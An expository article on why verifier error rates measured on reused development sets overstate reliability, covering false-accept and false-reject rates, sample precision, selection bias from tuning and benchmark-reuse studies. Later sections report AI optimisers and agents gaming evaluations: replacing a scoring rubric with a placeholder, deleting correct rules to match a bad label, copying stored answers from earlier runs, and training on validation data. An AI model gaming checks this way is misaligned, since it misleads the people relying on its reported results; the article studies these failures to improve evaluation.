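# Holdout Sets and Blind Test Sets: Why Development-Set Error Rates Overstate Verifier Reliability

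## Verifiers, their two kinds of error, and the data they are tested on

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate output, such as a hand-written rule, a test suite, a trained classifier or a language model with a prompt. The candidates may be proofs, answers, citations or code, and the person, model or process that produces them is the generator. Developers use verifiers where people cannot check everything, for instance to reduce how much reaches a human reviewer. They test a verifier on candidates whose true verdict, called the gold label, they already have. Gold labels usually come from experts or from a known answer.

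A small example comes from Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*. Sun collected 21 machine-written proofs for problems from FirstProof, a challenge made of research-level mathematics questions. Mathematicians had judged 11 of these proofs valid and 10 invalid, and Sun asked language models to tell them apart. GPT-5.4 with a plain grading prompt failed on 2.33 of the 10 invalid proofs, averaged over three runs. (The scoring was strict: a rejection counted only if the model also located a real flaw.)

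Suppose the developers of such a grader state that "it wrongly accepts 1% of bad solutions". To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what the 1% is a share of, how many bad solutions were tested, and what the developers had done with those solutions before measuring the error rate.

### Two rates from one table of counts

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is a wrong candidate that it lets through; a false reject is a correct candidate that it turns away. *An Agentic AI Framework with Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a complete set of counts for a language model that checks mathematical formulations of a drone-logistics problem:

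| | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 35 | 1 | 36 |
| Rejected | 4 | 33 | 37 |
| Total | 39 | 34 | 73 |

The false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, here 1/34, or 2.9%. The false-reject rate (FRR) is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, here 4/39, or 10.3%. Each rate uses only one column of the table. Most of the false rejects occurred because the verifier required notation, units or other details that the task did not require.

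It is easy to divide false accepts by the wrong total. The single false accept is also 1/36 of everything accepted, and some papers call that ratio the "false-accept rate". *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does so in an audit of six validators for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Its two main collections contain 268 kernels labelled wrong and 96 labelled correct. One validator, CUDA-Agent, accepted 214 kernels, of which 120 were wrong. The paper's "false-accept rate" is 120/214, or 56.1%. Its "miss rate", which corresponds to the FAR in the drone example, is 120/268, or 44.8%. The share of bad work among accepted candidates depends on the proportion of bad work the generator submits. The FAR does not change when only that proportion changes, so it describes the verifier rather than the verifier and the generator together.

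### Why accuracy is no substitute

Overall accuracy, the share of all candidates that the verifier classifies correctly, is a poor measure of false accepts. On a set of 900 correct candidates and 100 wrong ones, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a FAR of 100%. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem in scientific discovery, where valid solutions are so rare that a verifier can score a high accuracy by rejecting every candidate, including the valid ones.

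The same is true of less extreme verifiers. Two of the four set-ups that Sun compared classified 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, an accuracy of 86%. One read each proof sentence by sentence and misclassified one invalid proof and two valid ones, so its FAR on Sun's counts is 10%. The other, an agent that had to write out the reasoning behind every step, misclassified three valid proofs and no invalid ones, so its FAR is 0%.

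A FAR on its own is no better, because a verifier can lower its FAR to any level by rejecting more. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents. In one batch, between 68 and 75 of the 222 programs rejected every test case they received, which makes them useless despite a FAR of zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a milder case, a reward model that accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of correct ones.

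Many verifiers produce a score and accept whatever falls on the right side of a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Nie and colleagues measured this tradeoff on a set of competition problems, using a verifier that asks the model gpt-oss-120b for many separate judgments of a solution and counts the votes to reject. With no false rejects allowed, the verifier accepted every invalid solution, a FAR of 100%. Allowing an FRR of up to 5% lowered the FAR to 61.6%, and allowing up to 10% lowered it to 54.5%. In *Seven Blunders of SIV Testing*, an IBM research report on software that recognises people by their voices, Navratil and Nahamoo (2012) list quoting one rate without the other as a blunder and call such a figure meaningless.

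Graders are often evaluated by their correlation with human marks, which doesn't determine the FAR either. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic proof grader with human experts on 14 models and finds correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 between the average grades. An average can be accurate even when individual grades are wrong, because the errors can cancel. The paper also tabulates the grader's verdicts on all 840 solutions, and the most common confusion was between "incorrect" and "partial". Computing a FAR from such marks requires deciding whether a partly correct proof counts as a correct or a wrong candidate.

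### The same error under opposite names

Papers often report "false positives" and "false negatives" instead of a FAR, but these terms have no fixed meaning for verifiers. Some writers treat a verifier as a detector of flaws and call a flagged item "positive". In their usage, a false negative is a missed flaw, which is a false accept, and a false positive is a false reject. Writers who treat the verifier as looking for correct work use the terms the other way round.

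Sun takes the detector's view, while *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), on the closely related task of grading mathematical answers, takes the opposite view. The word "miss" is also ambiguous. In the speaker evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024), a miss is a false reject, or a failure to recognise the right person, whereas in the kernel audit it is a wrong kernel that was accepted.

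| Work | Wrong candidate accepted | Correct candidate rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | false negative | false positive |
| *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* | false positive | false negative |
| Nie and colleagues | counted indirectly: FAR = 1 − true negative rate | false negative |
| NIST | false alarm | miss |
| Li and colleagues | false accept, or miss | false reject |

The meaning of "positive" can change even within a single paper. When Li and colleagues compare their own audit with a rival screening method, they count violations as positives, so a "false negative" in that comparison is a violation that the method failed to flag. A "false positive rate of 1%" can therefore mean that 1% of bad work is accepted or that 1% of good work is rejected. To interpret the rate reliably, readers need to check what happened to a wrong candidate and which denominator was used.

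### How precise a measured rate is

Any rate measured on a sample varies by chance from one sample to the next. If a verifier accepts each wrong candidate with probability *p*, and the *n* wrong candidates in the test are independent of each other, the verdict on each has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of their average is *n* times smaller, and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

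standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For the FAR, *n* counts only the wrong candidates. Suppose the maker of the grader measured the 1% FAR on 1,000 solutions, 900 correct and 100 wrong. The standard error is then √(0.01 × 0.99 / 100), or about 1 percentage point, which is as large as the rate itself. Using 1,000 for *n* would give 0.3 points and make the estimate seem about three times as precise as it is. The maker would need about 1,000 wrong solutions to reduce the standard error to 0.3 points. The drone-logistics verifier, with one false accept among 34 wrong candidates, has a FAR of 2.9% with a standard error of 2.9 points.

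Even these figures are somewhat optimistic when the candidates are related. The drone-logistics counts come from repeated runs, and several of Sun's proofs are different attempts at the same problem. A verifier that misinterprets the problem is likely to misjudge all of those attempts, so ten such proofs provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

The formula also fails when a verifier makes very few errors or none. Sun's agent accepted none of the 10 invalid proofs, which gives a standard error of zero, but this doesn't show that the agent never accepts a bad proof. When the error count is very small, the result should be reported as an upper bound, the highest FAR compatible with the observed errors at a stated confidence. In an example from Navratil and Nahamoo, one error is observed in 100 trials, and the true rate could be as high as 3.5%.

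### Four kinds of data, told apart by access

The standard error covers chance and nothing else. It assumes that the verifier meets the test candidates as it would meet any others, and that depends on who has seen them. A teaching handout, University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, divides the life of a machine-learning system into training, development, testing and use, and advises a separate development set wherever someone might change the set-up after a first test. For verifiers it helps to define the sets by access:

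| Set | Who has seen it | What its results are for |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | The fitting procedure reads items and labels | Setting the verifier's parameters |
| Development set | Developers study items, labels and mistakes as often as they like | Choosing the next change |
| Holdout set | The fitting procedure never reads it, but developers may see results | Checking the verifier on data outside the fitting |
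| Blind test set | Nobody who shapes the verifier has seen items or labels | Stating the error rate after the freeze |

The freeze is the recorded point after which the model, the prompt, the threshold and the code no longer change. A prompted language model may not be fitted in the usual sense, but the worked examples in its prompt serve as a training set, and the candidates used to try out the prompt's wording are a development set.

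A holdout set can become a development set without any change to the file. Say a team scores its grader on holdout data and finds a FAR of 4%. It reads through the false accepts, adds a sentence to the prompt that warns against that kind of mistake, and scores again. The second FAR will tend to be too low because the team has now used the set to develop the verifier. The same problem arises if the team never reads the items but compares the totals for two prompts and keeps the better one. Each time the developers see any result from a set counts as a look, and the number of looks is worth recording.

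Papers do not use these names consistently. The Cambridge handout gives "validation" and "tuning" as other words for development, and "evaluation" as another word for testing. Elsewhere, a "validation set" may be data that nobody tuned on, and a "test set" may be a public benchmark that developers have scored against for years. NIST's 2024 list of common training data includes the test set from its 2021 evaluation, so a low error rate on those recordings would mean something quite different in 2024 than in 2021. The history of access to a set therefore matters more than its label, and a careful paper states that history. Li and colleagues do this for a group of artificial test kernels, noting that nobody has verified whether the kernels stayed sealed before anyone inspected the results, or stayed separate from threshold setting.

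A language model's training data may already contain the test. The FirstProof material that Sun used is public. Sun searched the logs and repeated every run in which the model had come across it, but this check can't detect what a model learned in training. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 21 cases with a one-line request to find flaws, Sun suspected leakage rather than skill. Sun had also improved the baseline's prompt in preliminary experiments. If those experiments used the same 21 proofs, the proofs were a development set for that prompt.

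### What "blind" means, and where the practice comes from

A blind test set is hidden from the people who shape the verifier, but this literature also uses "blind" in other senses. Most often it refers to the annotators, the people who assign the gold labels. In the kernel audit, two annotators judged 120 candidates without seeing what the validators or the audit had decided, and a third person settled the 29 on which they disagreed. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of human-graded proofs by language models, weren't told which model had written each proof. This kind of blinding keeps the verifier's decisions or a model's reputation from influencing the labels, but it doesn't stop a developer from tuning the verifier on the finished labels. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "blind" to describe a grader that works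 without a reference solution or marking scheme.

Such tests were routine in speech and biometric verification long before language models graded proofs. NIST has run speaker recognition evaluations since 1996, with an outside body choosing the data. Under the NIST (2012) rules, sites could develop on all evaluation data from earlier years, but nobody was allowed to listen to the new test recordings. Each site could submit up to three systems per test condition for official scoring, and the answer keys went out only after the deadline. Sites could then score as many other settings as they wanted, so the set was no longer blind. In a follow-up to its 2008 evaluation, NIST required sites to run their main systems unchanged on recording conditions they had not encountered before.

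These rules guard against over-tuning, which Navratil and Nahamoo give as one cause of the fifth blunder they list, the publication of over-optimistic laboratory results. An examiner over-tunes by repeatedly adjusting the engine's settings to improve the result on one data set, even a properly random one. The more settings the examiner adjusts and the more rounds there are, the less reliable the final figure is. Navratil and Nahamoo recommend taking part in blind evaluations such as NIST's, which use randomly selected data that the developers have not seen and cannot tune on.

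## How repeated tuning leaks the development set into the verifier

Navratil and Nahamoo had in mind an examiner who keeps adjusting an engine's settings. The developer of a verifier today can also change its instructions, its examples, its underlying model and the data it is scored on. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) describes the usual loop, in which a developer starts from a baseline, reads its errors, sorts them into kinds, tries a fix and tests again. Each step lets facts about particular candidates shape the verifier, even if the developer acts in good faith and never trains on the development set.

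Suppose a team has a language-model grader for mathematical solutions. The development set contains 200 wrong solutions and some correct ones. The first version of the grader accepts 20 of the 200 wrong ones, a FAR of 10%. Assume 10% is also the true rate, since nobody has tuned on the set yet.

### Rules and examples taken from observed mistakes

The team reads the 20 false accepts and adds rules to the grader's prompt to prevent them. One solution divided by a quantity that could be zero, so the team adds an instruction to check every division. Another used a theorem outside its conditions, so they add an instruction to check those too. After a few rounds, the rules have removed 18 of the 20 false accepts, and the FAR on the development set is 2/200, or 1%.

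The true FAR now depends on how well the rules catch mistakes that the team has not read. As an illustration, suppose they prevent only half as many errors on new data, 9 per 200 wrong solutions instead of 18. The true FAR is then 5.5%, more than five times what the team sees. In general, if a share *t* of the improvement carries over to new data,

true FAR = starting FAR − *t* × (starting FAR − development FAR)

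The true rate is 1% if *t* = 1 and still 10% if *t* = 0. The team can't determine *t* from the development set, because they wrote every rule while looking at those 200 solutions. The grader in the illustration did improve, but from 10% to 5.5%, not to the 1% measured on the development set.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on automated loops that rewrite prompts, judges whether a rule will carry over to new cases by whether it would still be correct if every case in the set were replaced. A limit on contract length passes this test if it comes from a published standard, but not if it was guessed from three failing cases that happened to exceed it, even if the wording is identical.

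Two of Wahi's measurements suggest how widely *t* can vary. In one run on contract editing, prompt changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 others. Nearly all of the gain carried over, though 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases. In the other measurement, a code-quality judge tuned on 15 directories of code gave exactly the reference score on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 include those 15, as Wahi's account of the labels implies, the judge matched only 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Tuning may not explain all of this drop, because senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a language model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39.

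The grader still makes two false accepts, and the team copies both into the prompt as worked examples with the correct verdict. The grader now rejects them, and the development FAR is zero. For those two solutions, however, the test only checks whether the model can find an answer already in its prompt. Wahi points out that an added example can overfit simply by being a copy of a tuning case, whereas an added instruction can overfit only by being too narrow. Wahi's system therefore checks each proposed change for stretches of roughly ten or more words taken from a tuning case.

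Removing the copied solutions from the score helps, but it doesn't remove the effect of choosing the examples. If the team tried several examples and kept those that gave the best result on the other 198 solutions, the prompt still depends on those 198. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) uses the term "context overfitting" for a prompt that looks good on the data that guided its construction and does worse in use.

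### Choosing the version with the best result

The stricter rules have also made the grader reject more correct solutions, so the team tries other wordings and models and keeps whichever does best. Picking the best result lowers the reported FAR even when all the versions are equally good.

Take 26 independent versions, each with a true FAR of 10%, and test them all on the same 100 wrong candidates. "Independent" means here that one version's mistakes give no hint about another's. Let *X* be the number of false accepts that a single version makes. The lowest of the 26 counts is at least *j* only if every version makes at least *j* false accepts, so

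P(lowest count ≥ *j*) = P(*X* ≥ *j*)²⁶

Adding up these probabilities for *j* = 1, 2, 3, and so on gives the average lowest count, which is 4.5. The best version therefore has an average FAR of about 4.5% on the development set, but it would have a FAR of about 10% on a blind test. Each version has a 2.4% chance of making four or fewer false accepts, so the chance that at least one of the 26 does is 46%.

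There is a shortcut for larger sets. The luckiest of 26 results lies on average 1.98 standard errors below the true rate. With 1,000 wrong candidates the standard error is 0.95 points, so the best version shows about 8%. (With 100 candidates the shortcut gives 4.1%, slightly too low, because counts this close to zero don't follow the bell curve well.)

| Independent versions, each with a true FAR of 10% | Average best FAR on 100 wrong candidates | Average best FAR on 1,000 wrong candidates |
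|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| 26 | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 7.1% |

According to Li and Long's general rule, choosing the best of *M* equally good prompts on *k* reused items biases the score by an amount on the scale of √(log *M* / *k*). A larger set therefore reduces the bias considerably, and the first few extra prompts add more bias than later ones. Li and Long also measured the bias on Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries that a model must sort by intent. With up to 64 ways of building the prompt and two different models, the bias grew as the rule predicts.

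Selection also favours versions with erratic scores. In one of Li and Long's simulations, most of the available prompts were brittle, meaning that their scores varied widely from sample to sample. Some looked perfect on a short test despite a high true error rate. Choosing the prompt with the best score on 32 examples selected a brittle one in 97% of trials.

In practice, versions of a verifier are rarely independent, which makes the effect smaller. Two wordings of the same prompt, for example, will mostly fail on the same candidates. If the errors of any two versions have correlation ρ, the luck they share moves all the results up or down together, so it can't favour one version over another. Only the remaining luck affects which version looks best, and its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent versions.

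*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) provides a realistic value for the correlation. The paper compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. For classifiers with equal error rates, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. At this correlation, the selection effect shrinks by a little over a third, and the best of the 26 versions would show an error rate of about 6.5% instead of 4.5%. If some versions are truly better than others, part of the best version's lead is also real.

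Setting the threshold is also a choice among versions, but neighbouring thresholds give almost identical verdicts, so the choice alone has little effect on the error rate. If the grader scores each solution and the team puts the threshold just above the highest-scoring of the 200 wrong ones, the development FAR is zero. A new wrong solution is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking, so it has a 1/201 chance of scoring highest, and the true FAR averages about 0.5%. This assumes that the 200 solutions are like new ones. After the team has written rules and examples for them, they probably score lower than new wrong solutions would, which would make the true FAR higher than 0.5%.

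The reported error rate also depends on when the team stops tuning. Suppose the team wants to announce a FAR of 5% or less. It keeps producing independent versions, each with a true FAR of 10%, until one reaches the target on 100 wrong candidates. Each version has a 5.8% chance of success, so the search takes about 17 versions on average. A reader who learns only the final result cannot know about the others.

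### Relabelling and dropping awkward items

The FAR can fall without any change to the verifier. For example, the team might check the gold labels of the first version's 20 false accepts and find that four of the solutions were correct. Moving these to the correct candidates lowers the FAR to 16/196, or 8.2%. All four corrections are right, but the result is biased because the team looked for label errors only where they counted against the verifier. Some accepted solutions labeled "correct" may be wrong, and each would add a false accept. If the team then drops six of the remaining false accepts as ambiguous, the rate falls to 10/190, or 5.3%.

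Li and Long work out the extreme case, in which someone can choose which items count towards the score. If the pool has plenty of items that the prompt gets right, that person can almost always report zero errors, whatever the true error rate.

Wrong labels that stay in the set cause a different problem, as Wahi's contract-compliance checker shows. A software bug had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, so an agreement without mandatory tax clauses was labelled "compliant". The checker correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the scoring counted this as an error. The automated optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt to make the checker's output match the label, which raised the score but made the checker worse.

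### Why counting the versions is not enough

If the team had written down all its versions before looking at any results, it could allow for the selection effect. The standard tool is the union bound: the chance that at least one of *K* results is badly off is at most the sum of the *K* separate chances. Combined with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its true value, it gives the number of items needed for all *K* measured rates to lie within ε of the true ones with probability 1 − δ:

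*n* ≥ ln(2*K*/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, one version requires 738 wrong candidates and 26 versions require 1,390. The requirement grows slowly with the number of versions, *K*, because *K* appears only inside a logarithm. The bound holds however strongly the versions are correlated.

A bound for versions chosen independently of the test items doesn't apply when each version depends on earlier results. Hubis and colleagues treat the developer as a function that takes the current version, the available data and the feedback from the test set, and returns the next version. Different feedback would have led to a different next version, so the team's final verifier depends partly on the test items.

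Repairing the bound requires counting every version the team might have built, including those it would have built if earlier results had been different. On *n* items, a version can make anywhere from 0 to *n* errors, so the first result can lead to as many as *n* + 1 different second versions. Mania and colleagues count up to (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) possibilities over *k* rounds, which is about 10⁵⁰ for 100 items and 26 rounds. The logarithm in the formula turns this power into a product, so the worst-case error grows roughly as √(*k*/*n*) instead of √(log *k* / *n*), the rate for versions fixed in advance. Going from 26 rounds to 104 therefore doubles the worst-case error instead of increasing it by 19%.

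Li and Long describe the same growth in terms of editing rounds, with their bound on the average bias rising after each round. Suppose a developer chooses among four edits in each round and always tests on the same 64 items. The bound is 10 percentage points after one round and 33 after ten.

Drawing a fresh test set for every version avoids the problem, but in the example with 26 versions this takes about 36,000 wrong candidates in total. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, show that if the analyst sees plain averages from a reused set, the data needed must still grow linearly with the number of versions in the worst case, and that a single adaptive step is enough to cause the failure. They connect this with "p-hacking", in which researchers let the data guide which comparisons they make and which tests they report, choices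 that the usual significance levels don't account for.

These are worst cases, and much-used benchmarks have often held up far better.

### A classifier that appears to predict random labels

The same group (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) demonstrated the danger with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 items each. Every item had 10,000 numerical attributes and one of two labels, all drawn at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

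A hypothetical analyst measures how strongly each attribute correlates with the label on the training set. She then measures the same correlations on the holdout set and keeps an attribute only if its two correlations have the same sign and both exceed a small threshold in magnitude. From the attributes she keeps, she builds a classifier using the 500 with the strongest training correlations, each voting in the direction of its correlation. Many analysts would consider this careful because she confirmed every attribute on data outside the training set.

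Averaged over 100 runs, the resulting classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training and holdout sets. On fresh data it did no better than chance, or 50%. For a classifier fixed in advance, the standard error on 10,000 items would be half a percentage point, so the holdout result was off by about 26 standard errors.

The 63% follows from a short calculation. The threshold is one standard deviation of a chance correlation, which is 0.01 here. An attribute has about a 5% chance of passing it in the same direction on both sets, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass by luck. Their average correlation on the holdout set is about 0.015, far too weak for any one of them to be useful. But all 500 correlations have the right sign on this particular set, so together they shift the total vote toward the correct label by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6. The standard deviation of the total vote is √500, or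 about 22. A shift of a third of a standard deviation produces the correct label 63% of the time.

The selection effect for the 26 graders involved the luck of one version, whereas this analyst's classifier combines the luck of 500 attributes. A verifier made of many small checks can have the same problem if its developers keep each check because it helped slightly on the development set. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the data between training and testing, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the attributes and test the final classifier. Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set.

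### Automated optimisers and coding agents

Software that rewrites prompts or code can repeat this loop much faster than a person can. One cycle of Wahi's optimiser on a 100-case set took 14 minutes, so it could complete about 100 cycles a day if it ran nonstop. A developer who reads every error by hand might need months to complete that many.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, ran such a process for 200 rounds at a time. In every round, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies types of forest cover, and the process selected which change to keep using a fixed set of 2,000 examples. The researchers then judged each accepted change on 50,000 further examples that the process never used. The paper separates three sources of error: choosing the best of several candidates within a round, testing over many rounds, and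 letting later candidates depend on earlier results.

The simplest rule, which accepted the change with the largest gain on the reused set, accepted about 390 changes over 30 runs, and 75 of those changes brought no real improvement. Even so, the reused set overstated a total gain of about 7 percentage points by only 0.43 points. With 10,000 examples, the overstatement fell to 0.15 points, but 71 accepted changes still brought no improvement.

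A stricter rule that spread its error allowance over all 1,600 possible comparisons accepted no false improvements at either size, although it doesn't correct for adaptive dependence. Selection and repeated testing therefore seem to have caused most of the false acceptances in this experiment. The model got its feedback from separate development data, and the reused set affected it only through decisions about which changes to keep.

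Many optimisers receive much more information than that. In Wahi's system, one model reads the failing cases and their verdicts and diagnoses the cause, and another drafts a change. Such an optimiser can write a rule for a single item, as the team did with its grader, and can do so in every cycle. The difference seems to matter in practice. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found hardly any overfitting in agents that saw only scores, but plenty in agents that could read the validation items and were told to maximise the result at all costs.

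An optimiser will also exploit scoring faults that a person would probably notice. One of Wahi's early prototypes replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained scores, so the test software filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was closer to the typical human score than the judge's own marks had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the broken prompt.

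Agents that can read files can get the expected answers without any tuning. In another of Wahi's tests, agents reviewing contracts found stored results from earlier runs and copied the answers from them. They passed all 47 cases, including one that no honest analysis could pass because its label was a complaint about an ordinary full stop. Without access to the files, the same set-up passed 68.1% of the cases.

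## How much reuse has distorted results in machine learning at large

Two studies in 2019 checked whether reusing test sets had distorted results in machine learning, and neither found much distortion. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, and competitors on the website Kaggle submit many entries against the same leaderboard. According to the worst-case bounds, this much reuse should have made the best-known benchmarks uninformative long ago.

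### New images for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs with 10 and 1,000 classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10 they drew on the same larger pool of images, and two graduate students on the team played the part of the original student labellers. For ImageNet they took photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them under the original instructions. The new sets held 2,000 and 10,000 images. The team then ran classifiers from a decade of research on the old and new images. (The old ImageNet images were the official validation set, which most researchers used both for tuning and for reporting.)

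| Classifier | Accuracy on the old images | Accuracy on the new images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10: best classifier | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet: best classifier | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

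Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance accounts for only about one point either way. Either the classifiers adapted to the old images through years of tuning (a tuning gap), or the new images are harder despite the care taken (a population shift, meaning that the two sets contain different kinds of items).

Recht and colleagues could not tell from a single classifier whether test-set reuse or harder images had caused the drop in accuracy, so they compared many. If reuse had caused it, later classifiers should have lost more accuracy than earlier ones, because they had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. Instead, they lost less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the classifiers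 hardly changed. CIFAR-10 is also small enough for many more people to tune on, yet it showed no more sign of overfitting than ImageNet. The team could also recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest of their newly collected images. They concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Harder images lower the accuracy of weak classifiers the most, so this larger effect could still mask a small loss from tuning.

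The result is reassuring about rankings, but much less so for someone who has to state an error rate, such as a false-accept rate, because the old images gave the wrong rate, whatever the cause. The best CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 1.6% on the old images and 4.5% on the new ones, nearly three times as high.

Kaggle competitions offer a way to measure the effect of test-set reuse without rebuilding a data set. Entrants can check their scores on a public leaderboard during a competition, but a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, 2019) compared the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". This held for many kinds of data, models and entrants. The study suggested that small test sets might explain some overfitting, and in response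 one peer reviewer asked for a plot of overfitting against test-set size and a recommended minimum size (NeurIPS, 2019).

### Whether a short description can reproduce the gain

One explanation for these results is that successful strategies are simple. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores but usually ends up with a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A list that short can hold little information about the quirks of particular test items.

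Bertran and colleagues tested this with research agents, which are language models that write training code, run it and revise it. They used eight data sets, including census records, photographs, text and human preferences between answers. On each, an agent called the explorer tried up to several hundred versions of a model. It saw only each version's overall score on a validation set, which served as its development set. Whenever a version beat the best score so far, another agent condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another of at most 32. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then built a model from the prompt and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the explorer's code or notes. One prompt, for a task on judging the sentiment of sentences, consisted of the name of a ready-made language model, a few training settings and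 an instruction to train until time ran out.

The explorers set 41 records. For 38 of them, the reproducers beat the explorer's validation score or came within 5% of it, whether the prompt had 64 tokens or 32. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With an empty prompt, reproducers reached only about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts conveyed the improvements. In a further test on text prediction, 16 tokens were still enough but 8 were not. The explorers' scores on a separate holdout set stayed close to their validation scores throughout. Explorers who learned only whether a version had beaten the record did just as well.

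Short prompts limit overfitting for the same reason that a short list of versions does. There are only so many prompts of 32 tokens, and anyone could write out the full list without looking at the validation data. The union bound therefore applies to the reproducer's model, even though the explorer's search was adaptive. For prompts of up to *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens, tested on *n* items, the measured error lies within this margin of the true one with probability 1 − δ:

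margin = √( ((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*) )

With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 items, the margin is 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is far wider than the gaps Bertran and colleagues observed, partly because the formula treats every string of tokens, including gibberish, as equally likely. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's, so it is less reassuring than the experiment.

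Even so, a tolerance of 5% is generous when small error rates matter. The grader from the earlier illustration rejected 99% of the wrong solutions in the development set but would reject only 94.5% of new ones. Because the first figure is just 4.8% higher than the second, a reproduction that scored 94.5% would count as matching the grader, although its FAR would be five and a half times as high.

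The researchers then tried to make their agents overfit. They let the explorers read the validation items and labels, and told them that their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. They also used smaller validation sets on five of the eight tasks (on CIFAR-10, 200 images instead of 5,000) and deliberately wrong labels on two. The agents responded by training their models on the validation data. Out of 102 records, 38 were more than 10% better on the validation data than on the holdout data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of those 38, but matched 58 of the other 64.

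So the method detects gross overfitting. Because access, instructions and set size changed together, we can't separate their effects in this experiment. Training directly on the test items is also much cruder than what a verifier's developers normally do.

### Searches that did go wrong

An agent can overfit even when it isn't told to put a high score above everything else. A recent example comes from *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how quickly language-model agents operate a computer. Running every task is expensive, so the researchers wanted a small subset that would predict an agent's score on the full set. In one experiment, they let a coding agent search for a better way to choose the subset and make the prediction.

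The coding agent had the results of six models on 107 tasks. Each method it proposed had to select 32 of the tasks and predict a model's score on all 107. To test a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. They reported only the resulting validation error to the agent. They also tested each method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

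Over a search through 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the withheld seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. Anyone who saw only the validation error would have thought the problem was solved, but the search had not improved predictions for a new model. A single withheld model can't give a precise estimate, and some of the final gap between the two errors was there from the start, perhaps because the seventh model was harder to predict. But the gap grew from about 1.5 points to 4 during the search.

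The number of methods was modest. This search was probably so vulnerable because the agent had only six models to work with. It had 107 tasks, but the methods had to carry over to new models. By Li and Long's rule, choosing among 34 options on six items allows about 29 times as much bias as the same choice on 5,000.

Research agents have also had trouble on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent makes many attempts at a competition and submits one, usually the one with the best validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. In that work, longer searches made the final submissions worse, which looked like overfitting.

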